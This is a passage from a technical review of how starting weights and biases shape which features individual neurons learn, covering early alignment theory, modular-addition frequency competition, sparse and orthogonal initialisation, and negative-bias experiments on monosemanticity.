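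These results describe how each neuron's direction is determined, but a direction can combine several features. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) shows that when the examples are orthogonal, each neuron quickly lines up with a combination of them determined by its starting activations. A neuron with a positive output weight keeps responding to the positive examples that activate it at the start and stops responding to negative ones. With ten positive examples, a random neuron keeps five on average, and the chance that it keeps exactly one is about 1%. If each example stands for an unrelated feature, almost every neuron is polysemantic after alignment. The number of possible directions also grows as $2^n$ with orthogonal data, so the neurons need not form a few large groups.

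*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reaches the opposite result for data that form $K$ clusters. It also studies a two-layer ReLU network, in which the hidden weights start small and random and the output weights start at zero. Early in training, each neuron specialises in one cluster, because any position that mixes clusters is unstable. Each neuron is equally likely to specialise in any of the clusters, with probability $1/K$ for each, independently of the other neurons. When there are many more neurons than clusters, many neurons therefore specialise in the same cluster.

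### When one feature wins a neuron

A simple calculation helps explain why some tasks produce mixtures and others specialists. Suppose a neuron has a fixed total length and matches feature $i$ with strength $u_i$, so that $\sum_i u_i^2=1$. Suppose also the benefit from each feature grows as $u_i^q$. The table compares a neuron devoted to one feature with a neuron divided equally between two.

| Exponent $q$ | Benefit from one feature | Benefit from two | Better choice |
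|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Mixture |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | One feature |

With orthogonal examples and a single output, $q=1$ because the neuron's response to each example is proportional to its match. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, $q$ is 2 at first because encoding and decoding each contribute one factor. The feature benefit alone then doesn't concentrate a neuron on one feature. If a neuron squares its total and has a separate output weight for each feature, $q$ is 3 and the strongest match grows disproportionately fast. ReLU neurons with overlapping features don't always fit a simple power, so the table leaves out some cases, including the clustered data above.

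### Which neuron activates first

Early alignment describes the time before any neuron has grown. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), a framework for two-layer networks with very small starting weights, also describes what comes next. It divides neurons into active ones and dormant ones, which are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the output. Dormant neurons are still learning, unlike dead neurons.

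The framework alternates between two steps. First, every dormant neuron turns independently to increase its utility, which measures how well its output correlates with what the active neurons still get wrong:

$$U_i(\theta_i;r)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta_i),\,r(x)\rangle\big],\qquad r(x)=y(x)-f_{\text{active}}(x).$$

Here $\theta_i$ contains all the weights of neuron $i$, $f_i$ is its contribution to the output, and $r$ is the remaining error. When a dormant neuron grows large enough to noticeably affect the loss, it joins the active neurons, which then adjust together to reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes $r$, which changes the utility that the remaining dormant neurons increase. The loss plateaus for long periods while dormant neurons change direction, then drops suddenly when one activates.

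The utility of a neuron's direction, $\bar\theta_i=\theta_i/\lVert\theta_i\rVert$, determines how fast the neuron grows. With a learning rate of 1,

$$\frac{d\lVert\theta_i\rVert}{dt}=\kappa\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert^{\kappa-1}\,U_i(\bar\theta_i;r),$$

where $\kappa$ is 2 for a ReLU neuron and 3 for a neuron that squares its total. The neuron activates when its length reaches 1. That happens when its accumulated utility,

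$$S_i(t)=\int_0^t \kappa\,U_i(\bar\theta_i(s);r)\,ds,$$

reaches a threshold $c_i$ that depends only on its starting length:

$$c_i=\ln\frac{1}{\lVert\theta_i(0)\rVert}\ \text{ for }\kappa=2,\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{\lVert\theta_i(0)\rVert}-1\ \text{ for }\kappa=3.$$

The starting direction therefore determines how soon a neuron begins to accumulate utility, and the starting length determines how much it needs. If $\kappa=2$, two neurons with starting lengths of 0.01 and 0.02 have thresholds of 4.6 and 3.9, so the smaller neuron can still win if its average utility is 18% higher. If $\kappa=3$, the thresholds are 99 and 49, and the smaller neuron needs about twice the utility of the larger one.

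In this framework, neurons compete for features even without a penalty. Once an active neuron has fitted a feature, that feature is gone from the remaining error, so it no longer provides utility to the other neurons. Kunin and colleagues describe this competition in a simplified transformer, where the first attention head to reach its threshold learns the strongest component of the data that no active head has captured. The remaining heads then turn towards the next strongest component.

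ReLU neurons that line up with the same feature don't necessarily eliminate one another. With $\kappa=2$, they grow at the same proportional rate, so the ratios between their lengths stay the same. The feature is then spread over several neurons in unequal shares that depend on the starting weights. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) tested a prediction of this kind without regularisation. In 20 runs at each of three widths (4, 16 and 64 neurons), it compared each neuron's share of the learned function with a share calculated from the starting weights. The starting weights predicted the uneven division.

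With $\kappa=3$, the larger neuron also grows faster in proportion to its size, so a small lead becomes a large one.

The data can affect which features a network learns first more than the starting weights do. Kunin and colleagues applied their framework to modular addition with squared activations and a vector encoding the numbers. They concluded that the network learns the frequencies in this vector from strongest to weakest. In a network of 18 neurons, with a vector containing three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the neurons formed one group for each frequency. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the result to sequences of operations from any finite group, where the encoding again determines the order of learning. The starting weights have the most influence when the features are equally strong, because the data then gives no feature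 an advantage.

### The lottery inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 23, for example, 20 plus 5 is 2. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 22 and has to return their sum modulo 23. Each of the 23 possible numbers has its own input, so a neuron has 23 incoming weights. It also has 23 outgoing weights, one for each possible answer.

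Any list of 23 weights is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, with frequencies from 1 to 11. Wave $k$ adds $\alpha\cos(2\pi kj/23+\phi)$ to the weight for number $j$, where $\alpha$ is the magnitude and $\phi$ is the phase, which shifts the wave sideways. Each frequency is a feature, and a neuron with random weights starts as a mixture of all 11.

He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers. After training, each neuron had a single dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The phases in each frequency group were spread evenly around the circle, and the neurons' magnitudes were similar.

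The race that explains this result takes place separately in each neuron. For a given frequency, let $\alpha$ and $\phi$ describe the wave in the incoming weights, and $\beta$ and $\psi$ the wave in the outgoing weights. The two waves cooperate best when $\psi=2\phi$. The phase misalignment is $\delta=2\phi-\psi$, measured as an angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. For a modulus $p$, small starting weights and squared activations, training approximately follows

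$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\alpha}{dt}&\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos\delta,\\
\frac{d\beta}{dt}&\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos\delta,\\
\frac{d\delta}{dt}&\approx -p\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin\delta .
\end{aligned}$$

Both magnitudes grow fastest when the misalignment $\delta$ is zero, don't grow at all when it is 90 degrees, and shrink when it is larger. If the magnitudes start out equal, $\delta$ moves towards zero according to the third equation, and it moves faster as the magnitudes increase, so alignment and growth speed each other up.

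No equation for one frequency contains the magnitude or phase of another. Frequencies therefore don't suppress each other at this stage, and the winner simply outgrows the rest. In the simplest case, $\delta$ is zero and $\alpha$ is $\sqrt2\,\beta$, which leaves

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=2p\,\beta^2 .$$

The reciprocal $1/\beta$ therefore falls at the same constant rate for every frequency. If two frequencies start with magnitudes of 0.0011 and 0.0010, their reciprocals are about 909 and 1,000. When the larger magnitude reaches 0.1, its reciprocal is 10 and the other's is about 101, so the smaller magnitude is only about 0.0099. The larger magnitude started 10% ahead and is now about ten times the smaller. If growth had been proportional to size, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

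He and colleagues proved that when all frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. The result holds with high probability for large $p$ under some further conditions, and the time this takes is roughly proportional to $\log p/(p\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is now the starting magnitude. With 11 frequencies and random phases, the smallest misalignment averages 15 degrees. He and colleagues call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's magnitude and phase are set randomly before training.

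Ordinary random weights also give the frequencies different magnitudes. Numerical solutions showed that larger magnitudes and smaller misalignments both help a frequency win, but the theorem doesn't determine the winner when one frequency has the larger magnitude and another is better aligned.

### From the proof to ReLU networks

The theorem covers squared activations, very small initial weights and training in infinitely small steps on the complete set of pairs. The 512-neuron network instead used ReLU, a standard initialisation scheme followed by normalisation, and the AdamW optimiser. Each of its neurons ended with one frequency, as the theory would predict, but the theorem does not prove that this happens under those conditions.

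In practice, squared activations also let a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the others and dominate the output, as one would expect with $\kappa=3$ in Kunin and colleagues' equation. ReLU networks produced neurons of nearly equal magnitude.

He and colleagues gave several reasons to think that the theory is still informative about ReLU. A network trained with ReLU kept perfect accuracy when they replaced its activation function with squaring or the absolute value, but accuracy fell to 3.6% when they replaced it with a cube. They also started each ReLU neuron with a single frequency. The neurons mostly kept it, although small amounts of some of its multiples appeared, such as 3 and 5 in the incoming weights of a neuron that had started with frequency 1. He and colleagues proved that, for a large modulus, this leakage weakens with the square of the multiple. These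 results show that a ReLU neuron tends to keep a dominant frequency, but they don't establish which frequency becomes dominant when a neuron starts with a random mixture. A stronger test would predict the dominant frequency in all 512 neurons and count the correct predictions.

Features are expected to be on separate neurons at this width, since the formula for the L1 model gives only about 0.05 shared neurons for 11 features and 512 neurons. The modular-addition network differs more clearly from the L1 model in that its other neurons duplicate features. This duplication is useful because each neuron's output contains errors that depend on its phase, and neurons with different phases cancel out these errors. A narrow layer may leave a frequency without any neuron.

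Competition within a neuron does not always eliminate the losing frequencies. When He and colleagues trained on only 75% of the pairs, the network first memorised them, and its neurons still contained traces of other frequencies. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights, then removed these traces.

### An earlier study of competing frequencies

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether a modular-addition network's initialisation predicts which frequencies it uses. The network turned each number into a list of 128 trainable values, called its embedding, then passed the embeddings of two numbers through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The frequencies competed in the embedding, which all the neurons share, so the study concerns which features the network learns, not which neuron learns each one.

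Only three to five frequencies survived training. Ding and colleagues trained each of ten random embeddings 50 times with different starting weights in the rest of the network. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the starting strength of one frequency directly. It survived nearly every time when it started much stronger than the others, and rarely when it started much weaker. This intervention is good evidence that starting strength influences survival and isn't merely associated with it.

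A classifier that used the starting strength and early growth of each frequency predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. This figure means little without the proportion of survivors in the data, because most frequencies die. One of the paper's experiments used a modulus of 59, which gives 29 frequencies. If three to five of them survived, a rule that always predicted death would be right 83% to 90% of the time. Some frequencies that started near zero also survived, so the starting strength influences survival but does not fully determine it. The networks had no L1 penalty, but they did use strong weight decay, which also penalises the weights.

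### How the starting scale changes the outcome

All the theorems about early alignment depend on small starting weights. With large ones, a network can fit its data while each neuron hardly changes. For example, if a neuron's incoming weights have length 10 and its output weight is also 10, training can raise its contribution by 1 on an active input of length 1 by moving the incoming weights by only 0.1, which rotates them by less than 0.6 degrees. If many neurons contribute to the increase, each one's weights rotate even less.

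In the limit of very large starting weights, a network undergoes what researchers call lazy training. It behaves like a fixed set of random neurons with adjustable output weights and small linear corrections. The starting weights still determine what each neuron responds to, but mostly because the neuron keeps its random initial direction. No single feature comes to dominate the neuron, so there is little reason to expect it to become monosemantic.

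Practical networks lie between these extremes. He initialisation gives a neuron's incoming weights a length of about 1.4 however wide the layer is, which is much larger than the tiny lengths in the theorems. The order of events may be less clear in these networks, because neurons can start affecting the output before they have finished turning. Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves don't always fall in visible steps.

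Smaller starting weights can also have some of the effect of an L1 penalty. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe this for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights whose product is that input's coefficient. If many sets of coefficients fit the data, training from small weights comes close to the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, even though the loss contains no penalty. But each chain belongs to one input from the outset, so the result covers which inputs the network uses and not how two features compete for a neuron.

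Making the starting weights smaller can prevent a network from fitting its data. Boursier and Flammarion's 2024 paper gives an example with three data points that two ReLU neurons could fit exactly. If the starting weights are small enough, all the neurons that have positive output weights and respond to at least one point line up in the same direction and then act as a single neuron, so the network never fits the data, however many neurons it has. Their 2025 paper shows that the same effect can help when the targets are noisy, because the network then learns the underlying linear relationship without fitting the noise.

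The theory is also largely limited to two-layer networks. Kunin and colleagues proved that their framework matches gradient descent in diagonal linear networks as the starting weights approach zero, but there is still no general proof for two-layer networks. In a deeper network, the inputs to a middle layer change while its neurons are turning, so the neuron that best matches a feature at the start may no longer do so once the earlier layers have learned.

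## Aligned, orthogonal and sparse starting weights

In the L1 model, two features usually share a neuron because both happened to start with their largest weight on it. Better starting weights might make this coincidence rarer. We can deduce from the model's equations how different initialisation schemes would perform, but few experiments have tested these predictions directly.

### The limit on independent draws

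Most initialisation schemes draw each feature's weights from the same distribution, independently of the other features' weights. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a feature's largest weight is on neuron $k$. Both features in a pair have their largest weight there with probability $p_k^2$, so the pair collides somewhere in the layer with probability

$$\sum_k p_k^2=\frac1m+\sum_k\Big(p_k-\frac1m\Big)^2\;\ge\;\frac1m .$$

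The probability is lowest, at $1/m$, when every neuron is equally likely to hold the largest weight. If four neurons hold it with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.30 instead of 0.25.

The shape of the distribution therefore makes no difference as long as it treats all neurons alike. Normal weights, uniform weights and weights that are mostly zero all give any two features a $1/m$ chance of colliding. A distribution that favours some neurons raises that chance, so the expected number of collisions is never below the $n(n-1)/2m$ of the ordinary random start.

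This limit covers only how many collisions occur. In the L1 model, only collisions with opposite signs persist. Making every starting weight positive would remove opposite signs at the start, but they could reappear during training. Two encodings of length 1 made of positive random weights have an inner product of about 0.64, so with 256 features the total interference would be far stronger than the feature benefit and could push weights below zero. The analysis of the race would then no longer apply.

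To reduce collisions below the limit, a scheme has to coordinate the weights of different features or use knowledge of what the features are.

### Starting near the identity

The most direct way to coordinate the weights is to start the weight matrix near the identity. Feature 1 gets a large weight to neuron 1, feature 2 to neuron 2, and so on, while all other weights start small and random. In a layer of 256 neurons, the L1 model's ordinary starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the largest of a feature's 256 weights is typically about 0.19. Adding 0.5 to one chosen weight per feature would make it much larger than the others. The race preserves the order of the weights, and weak interference is unlikely to overturn such a large lead, so each feature should end up on its own neuron, the one the designer chose.

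The scheme works in the L1 model because each feature is a single input, so each row of the matrix corresponds to one feature. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and a dog's head is a pattern across many of them. Starting from the identity matrix would give each pixel its own neuron and spread the dog's head feature over many neurons. That feature's largest weight could easily fall on the same neuron as another feature's largest weight.

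A designer who wants to align neurons with features must therefore know the features' directions, though not what the features mean. An algorithm could in principle estimate these directions from data before training. Researchers have tried versions of this in sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find such directions.

The post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* tested using data to set an autoencoder's starting directions, since the data contain the true features. The test data were artificial, so these features were known. Before any training, the average similarity between the true features and their best-matching directions in the autoencoder was about 0.65, where 1 means a perfect match, compared with less than 0.30 for an orthogonal start. Some versions that deliberately collected rare features reached a similarity of 0.99 up to about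 10% sooner.

The head start was therefore much larger than the saving in training time. A unit with a similarity of 0.65 to its intended feature can also still mix in other features. If a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.65 along one feature, the rest of it has a length of 0.76. If the rest is spread over hundreds of other features, it matters little, but if it all lies along one other feature, the unit matches that feature better than the intended one. An average similarity doesn't distinguish between these cases.

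A simple method discussed in the comments on the post sets each unit's direction to a randomly chosen data point. The draws are still independent, so some features can be drawn several times and others not at all. If there were 1,000 equally common features, each data point contained exactly one, and the autoencoder had 1,000 units, every unit would start with a single feature, but about 37% of the features would have no unit. A rarer feature, present in one example out of 10,000, would be missing from the 1,000 chosen points about 90% of the time. If data points contain several features, as they do in language models, the units start as mixtures.

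Large sparse autoencoders usually start with weaker forms of alignment. The recipe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) draws the decoder's directions at random and makes each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Each unit then reads and writes the same direction, but that direction has no particular relation to any feature. A recipe Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread also sets the starting biases from a data sample, so that each of $m$ units is active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the sample, which is 1% for a million units. Anthropic considered this important for avoiding dead units.

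Other researchers used the data to restrict the starting directions. The outputs of a language model's attention layers occupy only part of the available space, and random directions mostly point outside it. In a million-unit autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B, starting inside the occupied part and using a modified optimiser reduced the share of dead units from 87% to below 1%. This share measures only whether units are used at all, and an active unit can still respond to two unrelated features.

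### Orthogonal encodings can still collide

Orthogonal initialisation sets the features' encodings at right angles to each other, so no feature interferes with another at the start of training. It does this without identifying the features.

But orthogonal encodings can have their largest weights on the same neuron. Take two features and three neurons, with the encodings

$$W_1=(0.707,\;0.5,\;0.5),\qquad W_2=(-0.707,\;0.5,\;0.5).$$

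Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product is $-0.5+0.25+0.25=0$. But both are strongest on neuron 1, with opposite signs, so this is a benign collision.

In the L1 race, the threshold for each encoding is about $1/1.707$, or 0.59, so the weights of 0.5 shrink relative to the weight of 0.707. The positive part of the inner product then shrinks relative to the negative part. The total becomes negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and interference never acts. Both features end up on neuron 1, and neurons 2 and 3 go unused.

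In this example, orthogonality makes it more certain that the largest starting weight, which is set by chance, determines which neuron learns the feature. Interference is the main process that could prevent this, and orthogonal starting weights remove it at the beginning of training.

Orthogonality prevents some collisions. The squared weights on one neuron can sum to at most 1, so a large weight for one feature limits the weights for the others. For example, two features can't both start with weights above 0.707 on the same neuron. The largest weights in wide layers are much smaller than this, so the constraint has little effect there. A rough calculation suggests that random orthogonal encodings collide about 15% less often than independent ones with 256 neurons, but only 2% or 3% less often with 4,096.

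The reduction in interference also matters mainly in narrow layers. For 256 features with independent random encodings of length 1, the squared positive overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 0.5 in a layer of 256 neurons and 0.03 in a layer of 4,096. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) optimised the feature directions in *SynthSAEBench*, their artificial data for testing sparse autoencoders, to be as orthogonal as possible, but noted that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are already nearly orthogonal. Even with ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions, a direction's largest overlap with any other averages less than 0.1.

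An unreviewed test published on a personal website compared orthogonal weights with ordinary random ones. The networks had eight input features and hidden layers of 12 neurons, enough for every feature. With an L1 penalty on the weights, the average interference score over ten seeds was 8.70 for random weights and 8.11 for orthogonal ones, which is 6.8% lower. The scores with random weights had a standard deviation of 1.45 across seeds. If the orthogonal runs varied about as much, the difference of 0.59 is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

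Another problem is that the score measures how much feature directions overlap, not which neuron learns each feature. After training each network, the experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 units on its 12 hidden activations and calculated how much the autoencoder's directions overlapped, counting important features more heavily. Two features at right angles add nothing to this score even if both are spread over the same neurons, and 16 directions in 12 dimensions must overlap somewhat even if each neuron represents one feature. The test is therefore weak evidence that orthogonal weights reduce overlap between directions, and it doesn't show whether fewer features shared a neuron.

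### Weights that start at zero

A sparse start sets most of the weights to zero. Its effect depends on how the scheme chooses the few nonzero ones.

If a sparse initialisation chooses the nonzero weights at random and independently for each feature, every neuron is still equally likely to hold a feature's largest weight, so the collision rate remains $1/m$. In the extreme case, each feature has only one nonzero weight, so there is no race between neurons and any collisions are present from the start. Malign collisions do more damage here because the losing feature has no other nonzero weight, and an encoding of all zeros gets no feature benefit. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, we expect about eight collisions. About four would leave two features sharing a neuron, and the other four would each permanently lose a feature.

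Choosing the nonzero weights neuron by neuron, with one randomly chosen feature for each neuron, would prevent features from sharing neurons in the L1 model. No two features would start on the same neuron, so their encodings wouldn't overlap or interfere, and all the zero weights would stay at zero. The general limit doesn't apply because the features' weights are no longer independent. If a neuron's one nonzero weight is for dogs, its weight for aeroplanes must be zero.

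The drawback is that some features may not get a neuron. Of 256 features, an expected 94 get no neuron in a layer of 256 neurons, and about 5 get none in a layer of 1,024. The scheme also relies on each feature being a single input. If a feature depends on 50 of 100 inputs and each neuron starts with nonzero weights for four random inputs, 94% of the neurons receive at least part of the feature, even though each neuron's weights are sparse.

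A weight that starts at zero may not stay there, even in the L1 model, because interference can move it, although feature benefit can't. Suppose the encoding is $(0.8, 0)$ for dogs and $(0.6, 0.5)$ for aeroplanes. Their inner product is 0.48, so interference pushes the dog feature's zero weight on neuron 2 at a rate of $-0.48\times0.5=-0.24$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.24, the weight becomes negative. It then has the opposite sign to the aeroplane weight on the same neuron, as in a benign collision.

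In an ordinary network with separate incoming and outgoing weights, an incoming weight of zero usually changes at the first training step in which the neuron is active and the input is not zero. This is because the weight's gradient is the input's value multiplied by the error signal that reaches the neuron through its outgoing weights, and the weight's own size is not a factor. The main exception is a neuron whose bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights are all zero, which receives no gradient.

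The initial zeros could still influence what a neuron learns, because they affect which examples activate it at the start, and early alignment depends on those examples. But the neuron can turn towards a direction in which the weights that started at zero are nonzero.

### Connections that stay absent

A network can instead leave out connections altogether, so training can't restore them. Suppose neuron 1 receives only inputs 1 to 10 and neuron 2 receives only inputs 11 to 20. Neither neuron can then learn both a feature that depends only on inputs 1 to 10 and a feature that depends only on inputs 11 to 20.

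Disjoint connections prevent sharing only if the groups match the features. If dogs depend on inputs 1 and 11 and aeroplanes on inputs 2 and 12, both neurons receive information about both. If two features depend only on the first group, only neuron 1 can learn them, so they have to share it or one of them is lost. Disjoint connections require the same knowledge of the features as an identity start, but unlike with an identity start, training can't correct a wrong guess.

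### Sparsity enforced during training

The most extensive experiments with sparse weights impose sparsity during training instead of at the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code, starting with dense weights. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

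The optimiser still calculated gradients for the weights that the procedure had set to zero, so a connection could return if a single step made its weight larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. This differs from a sparse start, after which all weights can grow, and from fixed connections, which never change.

Gao and colleagues then measured how many connections the models needed for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

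One circuit contained a unit that was positive after an opening double quotation mark and negative after an opening single one. Because the two cases are alternatives, the unit is easier to understand as representing one feature, the type of quotation mark. In the L1 model, the same pattern would count as a benign collision between two features. Opposite signs on one neuron are therefore not enough to show that unrelated features ended up there by accident.

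With sparse weights, some units in the circuits had a single meaning across the whole training distribution, but others were still polysemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things, though much less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggested that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the model, or that their layers may have been too narrow.

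Accidental sharing could also survive this kind of training. If one neuron has large weights for both dogs and aeroplanes, a rule that keeps the largest weights will keep both. This is a deduction from the rule that the experiments didn't test, because they compared levels of sparsity and not different starting weights. The closest experiment to a sparse start removed most weights within the first few steps. It reached a similar final loss, but we can't tell from the loss alone how features are divided among neurons.

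Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and many of their neurons died during training. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post explaining the approach, describes the main advantage as certainty that the interactions between units are sparse.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But the extraction method could also find circuits that misrepresented the model. Drori tested it on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had never learned this task. Some units also had a different meaning in the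 extracted circuit than in the full model. Drori concluded that the extraction method was flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing single weights in complete models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on text not used to write it.

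About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, and 9.6% passed in Drori's. Only 1.5% passed in Drori's dense model. This is the most informative comparison, because Drori's two models had the same architecture and training text. In the dense language model Pythia-70m, 0.4% passed. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, but the method may have missed some interpretable weights because its rules could describe only simple patterns in nearby text.

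These figures describe weights, and a neuron can combine several interpretable weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined one neuron that responded mainly to numbers and had nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Whether this neuron represents one feature or several depends on how finely we divide features, but the inputs it responds to are related, unlike dogs and aeroplanes.

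*Sparse Transformer* (2026) imposes sparsity in the feed-forward layers of a language model with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the largest values and sets the others to zero. Its main model's neurons were highly monosemantic, scoring 0.866 on an automated interpretability test. This constraint, too, is part of the model and doesn't depend on particular starting weights.

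## Starting neurons with negative biases

A neuron's bias also has a starting value, which can be changed without knowing the features. In a ReLU neuron, a negative bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.4, for example, the neuron outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.4. In November 2022, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger reported starting every neuron in a layer with a high threshold, then counting the neurons that ended up responding to only one feature. That makes their paper, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, the most direct early test of an initialisation change.

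### A task with 512 known features

Jermyn and colleagues generated lists of 512 feature values. Each feature was present with probability $\epsilon=1/64$ and then had a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight features were present at a time. A fixed random matrix $P$ compressed each list $f$ into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the whole list from them:

$$x=Pf,\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b),\qquad y=W_2h .$$

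The loss was the squared error $\lVert f-y\rVert^2$. The hidden layer $h$ usually had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. But the input had only 64 dimensions for 512 features, so the features overlapped before they reached any neuron.

To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone at strength 1 and recorded the neuron's responses $a_1,\dots,a_{512}$, which a ReLU never lets fall below zero. The score is the largest response as a share of the total:

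$$r=\frac{a_{\text{largest}}}{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{512}} .$$

Jermyn and colleagues also added a tiny constant to the total, to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron never fires. A neuron that responds to dogs with 1 and to aeroplanes with 0.5 scores 0.67. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, so its responses to the other 511 features add up to no more than about 0.1% of its strongest response. They called the cut-off arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1.

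The bias affects this score directly. Suppose a neuron's weights point exactly along one feature's direction, and all directions have length 1. In 64 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 1/8, so with a bias of zero the neuron also responds weakly to about half of the other features. Those weak responses add up to about 25 times the main one, so the score is only 0.04. A bias of −0.4 removes nearly all of these weak responses. In this task, a neuron therefore needs a negative bias to count as monosemantic, however well its weights match a feature.

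### Equal losses, different neurons

The idea for the method came from runs with ordinary starting biases and different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. These runs reached essentially the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how these neurons solved the task.

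The unwanted outcome here was a broad mixture, whereas in the L1 model's collisions two features share a neuron. Both occurred even though there were spare neurons.

Jermyn and colleagues weakly believed that the solutions lay in separate basins, with no path of equally low loss between them. If such a path existed, they expected the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off, but it mostly stopped changing. This evidence is indirect, but the runs do show that the loss alone did not determine how the network divided features among neurons.

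The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases. Some such association was inevitable given how the score works. It took an experiment to test whether negative biases at the start would lead to monosemantic neurons at the end.

### From silence to the first activations

Jermyn and colleagues subtracted 1 from every starting bias. They estimated that the weighted inputs to a neuron typically had a size of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or 1/8, at the start, so a bias of −1 kept every neuron inactive. This made every gradient zero, so gradient descent alone could not have started training the network. They applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly shrank them towards zero until some inputs activated some neurons and gradient descent could start changing the weights. They switched the decay off for the second half of training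 so that the network settled into a minimum of the original loss.

With this schedule, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, including the low ones that had previously produced mixtures. The loss was about the same as before.

They then varied the starting bias at feature frequencies between 1/16 and 1/256. When the starting bias was below about $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$, between 30% and 50% of neurons became monosemantic, which is 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. This number dropped quickly as the starting bias moved closer to zero. Starting far below $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ made little difference, as expected, because the decay carries every such bias back through the same range.

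The formula $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ may not hold for networks of other shapes, because the runs that tested it all had eight features per input dimension. If the compressed features and the neuron's weights have length 1, the weighted inputs have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n\epsilon/3d}$ for $n$ features and $d$ input dimensions. With 512 features and 64 dimensions, this is $1.6\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which agrees well enough with the estimate. The critical bias should change if the ratio $n/d$ changes.

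The method also worked when some features were much more common than others, and on a second task in which the network had to produce a different random compression of the same features. The second task is a useful check because none of the network's outputs corresponds to a single feature. The network still developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the method was more sensitive to the starting bias, and only values near −1 worked well.

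### Why a barely active neuron might specialise

Jermyn and colleagues explained that the negative bias helps a trained network ignore weak signals for a feature, which are probably interference from other features. In networks trained with $\epsilon=1/64$, features had to reach a strength of about 0.4 before their monosemantic neurons responded. With $\epsilon=1/256$, fewer features were present at once, so there was less interference, and the threshold was about 0.3.

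Why a negative *starting* bias leads to such neurons is a matter of interpretation. One plausible explanation is based on the fact that a neuron's weights change only on inputs that activate it. Suppose a neuron's random weights match dogs with strength 0.38, aeroplanes with 0.30 and trees with 0.20. With a bias of zero, all three activate it, and training adjusts its weights on all of them. With a bias of −0.35, a dog at full strength activates it, but an aeroplane or a tree alone does not. Its first updates therefore come mostly from inputs with dogs. If those updates strengthen its match with dogs, dogs activate it more, and their lead over the other two features grows.

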